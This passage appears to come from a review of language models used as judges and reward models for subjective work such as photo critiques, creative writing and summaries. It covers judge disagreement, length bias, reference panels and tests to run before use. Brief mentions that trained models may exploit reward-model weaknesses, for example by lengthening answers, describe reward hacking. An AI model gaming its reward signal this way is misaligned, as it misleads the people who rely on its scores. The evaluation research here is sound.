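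The first of two checks that undermine that reading concerns length. The human critics wrote 54 words on average, while the models wrote 101 to 151 even when told to stay between 50 and 150. On a second measure, which counts shared wording, writing less was enough to lift Google's Gemma 4 31B above the human score of 0.147. It scored 0.101 with no word limit, 0.147 with the 50-to-150-word limit and 0.163 when told to write 30 to 60 words.

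For the other check, the researchers took 500 posts and kept the title and description but gave the model the wrong photograph or none. GPT-5.5 scored 0.651 for shared topics with the right photograph, 0.579 with none and 0.541 with the wrong one. Even without the right photograph, it scored higher than the human critics, who scored 0.51. The critics had a slightly harder test, with two critiques to match instead of three, but correcting for that lowers GPT-5.5's main score by only about 0.04. Across models and prompts, the right photograph added an average of 0.03 compared with none. Most of the similarity must therefore come from the photographer's description and a general style of critique. Stronger models used the photograph more, and Kimi K2.6 gained the most, 0.094.

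Ghiasvand and colleagues then tested judge models. For 100 of the posts, four judges saw the photograph, the description and two critiques, one by a person and one by a model, and chose the critique more useful to the photographer. The table shows how often each judge chose the model's critique. For the last column, the models writing the critiques were told to use 30 to 60 words.

| Critiques by | GPT-4o | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5, short critiques |
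|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 73% | 39% | 11% | 11% | 14% |
| InternVL3-8B | 81% | 38% | 12% | 9% | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 95% | 78% | 73% | 52% | 42% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 91% | 84% | 79% | 67% | 46% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96% | 95% | 94% | 84% | 64% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 99% | 97% | 85% | 75% |

All four judges preferred the critiques of the four larger models to the human ones, at least at the greater length, but they disagreed about the two small models. On identical pairs, GPT-4o preferred InternVL3-8B to the human critics four times in five, while Claude Opus 5 preferred the human critics ten times in eleven. Over all 600 pairs, these two judges agreed 52% of the time, compared with about 49% expected by chance given each judge's totals. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 agreed 86% of the time.

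GPT-4o disagreed with the others, but that doesn't prove it wrong, because no people were asked to make the same choice. The photographers who wanted advice would have been good people to ask.

People did check the judges on a different task, rating from 1 to 5 how similar two critiques were in substance. On 150 pairs, two human annotators gave an average of 2.6 and the four judges averaged between 1.8 and 2.6, where 2 means "mostly different". The judges agreed with each annotator at least about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. So the judges could identify the content of the critiques, but disagreed about which was more useful. Every pair had one critique by a model and one by a human, and two human critiques of the same picture might differ just as much.

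The models' critiques differed from people's partly because they covered more aspects of each photograph. Every model mentioned composition in at least 97% of its critiques and mood in at least 61%, compared with 48% and 11% for people. These counts come from keyword lists that miss points made in plain language, so the gap is probably smaller. One photographer wrote that a butterfly was out of focus and asked about the composition "besides" that. A human critic advised panning left so that the butterfly would face into the picture, while LLaVA-1.6, a small model, began by explaining that the butterfly was out of focus. A judge that rewards thoroughness may prefer the model's kind of answer.

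Model judges may also favour writing by language models as such. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), a model judge gave every story written by a language model a perfect mark for originality. Its marks differed significantly from people's on all 11 qualities tested.

### Why judges disagree

Two judges can notice the same things about a text and still prefer different ones. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, tested this with 21 judge models and 50,013 pairs of responses. Each judge chose the better response and separately said which had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity or detail. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 86% of the attribute comparisons, compared with 92% when they chose the same winner. (These figures leave out two judges with severe position bias, and any comparison on which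 a judge changed its answer when the order changed.)

Cao and colleagues then estimated how much weight each judge gives each attribute, using

P(judge prefers A) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …)

Here each *d* is positive if A has more of an attribute and negative if B does, and each *w* is the judge's weight for that attribute. *b* is a constant, and σ turns the total into the probability that the judge prefers A. Suppose caption A is wittier (*d* = 1), caption B is clearer (*d* = −1), and *b* is zero. A judge with weights of 2 for wit and 1 for clarity prefers A with probability σ(1), or 73%. A judge with the weights reversed prefers A with probability 27%, although both judges describe the captions identically.

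The estimated weights were stable within each judge but differed between judges, with an average correlation of 0.61. They can be changed without retraining any model, and fitting new weights to the labels in a target dataset raised average agreement with those labels from 66.5% to 72.0%. A magazine could use the same method to make a judge give strangeness as much weight as its editors do.

But when judges chose different winners, they agreed only 64% of the time on which response was more factually accurate and 68% of the time on which had the better strategy. A human study found the same overall pattern as the main study, but it covered only seven people and 23 selected cases.

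### Reward models and creative writing

The weights matter outside benchmarks because developers also use automatic judges in training. A *reward model* learns from people's preferences to score another model's output. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The language model therefore learns the reward model's errors as well as its accurate judgements.

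Suppose a reward model picks the better of two stories 80% of the time. In every 100 pairs, training moves the language model in the right direction 80 times and the wrong direction 20 times, a net gain of 60. If the reward model is right only 53% of the time, the net gain is 6. A consistent bias, such as one towards long answers, could easily outweigh so small a gain. *UniCreative* (2026) trains a creative-writing model with a reward model that compares two texts, partly because models that score one text at a time are easier to exploit by making the text longer.

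WritingPreferenceBench, first released in October 2025 and described in *Beyond Correctness* (2026), tests whether reward models recognise good writing without obvious clues such as errors or large differences in length. Twenty language models wrote responses to creative prompts, and automatic screening discarded about 15% of them for faults such as bad grammar or factual inconsistency. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creativity and style. A pair of responses entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators favoured the same one, the scores differed by at least a point, and the lengths didn't differ too much. The benchmark contains 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs.

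Reward models reach 95% on an older test that emphasises safety violations, factual errors and failures to follow instructions. On WritingPreferenceBench, four sequence-based reward models, which output only a number, averaged 52.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. Fourteen general models acting as judges averaged 53.9%. Their scores in English ranged from 46.4% for Qwen3-235B to 68.7% for ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro.

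The 52.7% is less damning than it looks. One of the four reward models, Nvidia's AceMath-7B, was built to grade mathematics. Its English scores are also identical to another model's in seven of the eight genres, probably because of a copying error. RM-Mistral-7B scored 62.6% in English, far above chance on 1,200 pairs. All 21 respondents were models, so nobody knows how often a new human reader would agree with the key.

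*Beyond Correctness* contrasts these results with 81.8% for reward models that write out their reasoning before scoring, but that is the best model's score in English. The three such models averaged about 65% across both languages, and the weakest scored 50.3% in Chinese. *RMGAP* (2026), which tests reward models on more varied preferences, found that a model that outputs only a number scored higher on writing (67.7%) than one that reasons first (62.4%). The advantage of reasoning may therefore be specific to one good model rather than general to models that reason first.

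The paper also emphasises large swings between genres, such as AceMath's score of 18.2% on Chinese poetry. Nearly all the Chinese poetry scores are multiples of one eleventh, so AceMath probably got two of 11 pairs right. The English scriptwriting scores imply about 23 pairs, and 13 of the 14 judges scored below 50%, three of them at 17.4%. Random guessing would score that low less than once in 700 attempts, so these judges seem to have had a definite preference opposite to the annotators'.

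The two responses in each pair were also only loosely matched in length. The preferred English responses varied in length three times as much as the rejected ones, which couldn't happen if every pair were closely matched.

Newer judges have not clearly done better. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested several on 526 of the pairs in June 2026. GPT-5.2 scored 52.7%, GLM-5.1 59.1% and Qwen3-32B, the best, 63.9%, with a margin of error of about four points. A rubric raised GPT-5.2's score to 57.2% but made little difference to most of the others. The test did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

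### A single agreement figure depends on the reference

When studies report that a model judge agrees with people as well as people agree with each other, they often compare the judge with the average of several people, but compare the people in pairs. An average is easier to match because individual quirks cancel out. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) reports that a judge's scores correlated at 0.715 with the mean of 16 experts, while pairs of experts correlated at only 0.158. If pairs agree only that much, one expert should correlate at about 0.34 with the mean of 16 others, which reduces the judge's lead from about 0.56 to 0.37.

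Whether judge models appear to match people can depend on whether they are compared with the average of several people or with one person at a time. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) studied answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages, each rated by three people and five judge models. On whether an answer met the stated requirements of the task, which raters can largely check, the judges' ratings had a correlation of 0.519 with the average of the three people, higher than the 0.474 between two people. When the judges were compared with one person at a time, the correlation was only 0.418, or 88% of the human level.

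The model judges reached only 58% of the human level on whether the language was acceptable, which is a more subjective question. Yet they agreed with one another about as much as people did (0.356 for the models and 0.357 for people). They shared a standard that people didn't, much like the five models that played Cards Against Humanity, which agreed with one another more than with the human players. Averaging several judges brought the scores closer to the models' shared standard, not to the human one.

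A single agreement score can also hide where a judge fails. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, reanalysed ratings of 400 commit messages, which are programmers' short descriptions of changes to their code. Six people and GPT-4 had rated how well each message explained what had changed and why. The table shows the agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) between GPT-4 and the median of the six people, and between each person and the median of the other five.

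| Spread of the six human scores | What: share of messages | What: GPT-4 | What: one person | Why: share of messages | Why: GPT-4 | Why: one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5% | 0.87 | 1.00 | 21% | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| One point | 46.5% | 0.51 | 0.79 | 29% | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Two points or more | 45% | 0.15 | 0.34 | 50% | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| All messages | 100% | 0.41 | 0.65 | 100% | 0.75 | 0.78 |

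The overall 0.41 for "what" combines good agreement on the few undisputed messages with almost none on the 45% that are disputed. A designer who tested only undisputed messages would report 0.87.

For "why", GPT-4 seems to do better than people on the disputed messages, but the difference between 0.63 and 0.57 is not statistically significant. Choosing items that people disagree about also biases such comparisons against those people. Suppose a designer picks only captions on which Ana and Ben disagree about whether they are funny. Ana and Ben then never agree with each other, while Cleo, who must side with one of them every time, agrees with each of them on half the captions on average. She scores higher because of how the captions were chosen, so her score doesn't show that her judgement is better than theirs.

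He and colleagues demonstrated this effect with ratings of code summaries. On summaries where all three raters gave different scores, GPT-4 Turbo appeared far better than a human rater. They then put a human rater in the judge's place and counted a summary as disputed when the other two raters disagreed. On those summaries, the human's apparent lead was larger than GPT-4 Turbo's. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve on the older judges. The same problem arises when a judge is tested on poems that divide raters.

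How closely a model judge agrees with humans depends on who is on the reference panel as well as on the items. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared Qwen2.5-32B's scores with those of two panels that had rated the same 1,600 news summaries. The model's scores had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, depending on which quality was rated, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. Increasing model size from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters raised the average correlation with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55 but left the correlation with the crowdworkers near zero.

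Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at over 0.6 with those of the rest, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. But their ratings depended on which news article a summary came from and hardly at all on which program had written it, which made them useless for ranking the programs. Both panels would have passed a standard reliability check. Narayanan doesn't claim that the experts were right, and the experts, unlike the crowdworkers, had seen one another's scores before their final round. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) likewise found that two other judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, agreed with experts more closely than the crowd did on three of four qualities. On the fourth, fluency, the judges also disagreed with the experts.

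A ranking based on many people's votes may match few of the voters' own preferences. *SlopBench* (2026) cites an analysis of 115 people who voted on chatbots' answers. The average correlation between each person's ranking of the chatbots and the overall ranking was only 0.04 by one method and 0.43 by another, so the measured disagreement depends heavily on the method.

### Experts who disagree are a moving target

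If crowds are a doubtful reference, a designer might train a judge to imitate experts. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tried this with nine experts who had scored business proposals on qualities such as innovativeness and market size. Before any adjustment, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, gave exactly the same score as one expert 34% of the time and as another 2%. Training on a few examples raised agreement with the second expert to 29% but barely changed agreement with the first.

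The experts had also described their criteria in a questionnaire, but adding these descriptions to one method of adjusting the model lowered its accuracy for seven of the nine experts. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely on knowledge they can't put into words, and that some of the stated criteria were rationalisations, since the experts filled in the questionnaire after scoring. A stronger model might make better use of the descriptions, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model given an editor's written criteria will judge as the editor would.

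When experts disagree, the designer also has to choose whether the judge should predict one named expert's scores, the panel's average or the distribution of the panel's scores, and then test the judge against that target. For an interpretive task, the distribution is usually the most informative.

### Tests before use

Before relying on a judge for an interpretive task, a designer should run at least these tests:

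1. Compare the judge with the people whose judgement the score is supposed to represent, and name them. Ask them for every verdict they consider reasonable, because forced choices can make the wrong judge look best.
2. Leave out each human rater in turn, and score that person and the judge against the same remaining raters.
3. Report the results separately for items on which people agree and items on which they don't. Use different raters to sort the items and to score them.
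4. Change the evidence. A critique should lose marks when the judge sees it beside the wrong photograph. Three of the five audio judges of generated music did not clearly pass a test like this.
5. Change what shouldn't matter, such as length, order and whether a person or a model wrote the text, and check that the verdict stays the same.
6. Include unusual answers that experts have accepted as well argued. A judge that fails them is grading conformity.

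GPT-4o's verdicts on the photo critiques would probably fail the fifth test. Cutting the models' critiques to 30 to 60 words lowered GPT-4o's preference for them by 19 points on average. Some of that drop may be justified, because shorter critiques also contain less advice.

### When human raters could go

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* that people agree too little about emotional support conversations to serve as a reference, so they would drop the human standard altogether. They would instead trust a set of model judges if judges from different companies agree, if the findings repeat with other judges, and if the scores reproduce a known ordering of older and newer models.

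The results of Mukherjee and colleagues are a strong objection, because model judges can agree with one another on a standard that people don't share. People can still be a useful reference when individuals agree little, because averaging their ratings increases reliability. If two raters correlate at 0.45, about the level Huang and colleagues report, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of ten raters a reliability of 0.89. Huang and colleagues concede that their scores correlate with human ratings at only about 0.40, and at less than half that on a stricter calculation. Their best evidence comes from artificial models designed to behave in known ways, for which the scores came out as predicted in 13 of 16 cases. Such a test, like one that uses a deliberately spoiled poem, can show without anyone's opinion that a judge detects a particular fault, but it can't show that people would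 find the version without the fault better.

To justify dropping human raters, a test would have to show that the judge is worse than a person by no more than a margin fixed in advance, including on disputed items. Suppose the margin is five percentage points, and the judge and a person whose ratings are left out of the reference both agree with it 70% of the time. The test would need roughly 1,000 pairs to have an 80% chance of showing that the judge is within the margin. If 45% of pairs are disputed, people would have to rate about 2,200 to get 1,000 disputed ones. The short-story study checked 100 texts, and the study of research reports checked ten pairs. The result would also hold only for similar work. A model trained to score well with the judge may exploit weaknesses that the original test didn't cover, so people would have to check again.

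A cheaper course is to let the judge compare everything and have people compare a random sample, which shows how far the judge's average is off. The saving depends on how often the two agree. If each picks either model about half the time, and the judge's verdicts cost next to nothing, the share of human ratings that a designer can save without losing precision is (2*a* − 1)², where *a* is the rate at which the judge agrees with a person:

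| Judge agrees with a person | Human ratings saved |
|---|---|
| 60% | 4% |
| 70% | 16% |
| 80% | 36% |
| 90% | 64% |

A language model can replace most of the human judgements on a checkable question, where agreement can reach 90%. On the pairs of competent jokes in *HumorGen*, the ceiling for matching one person was about 65%, so even a perfect judge would save only 9% of the human judgements.
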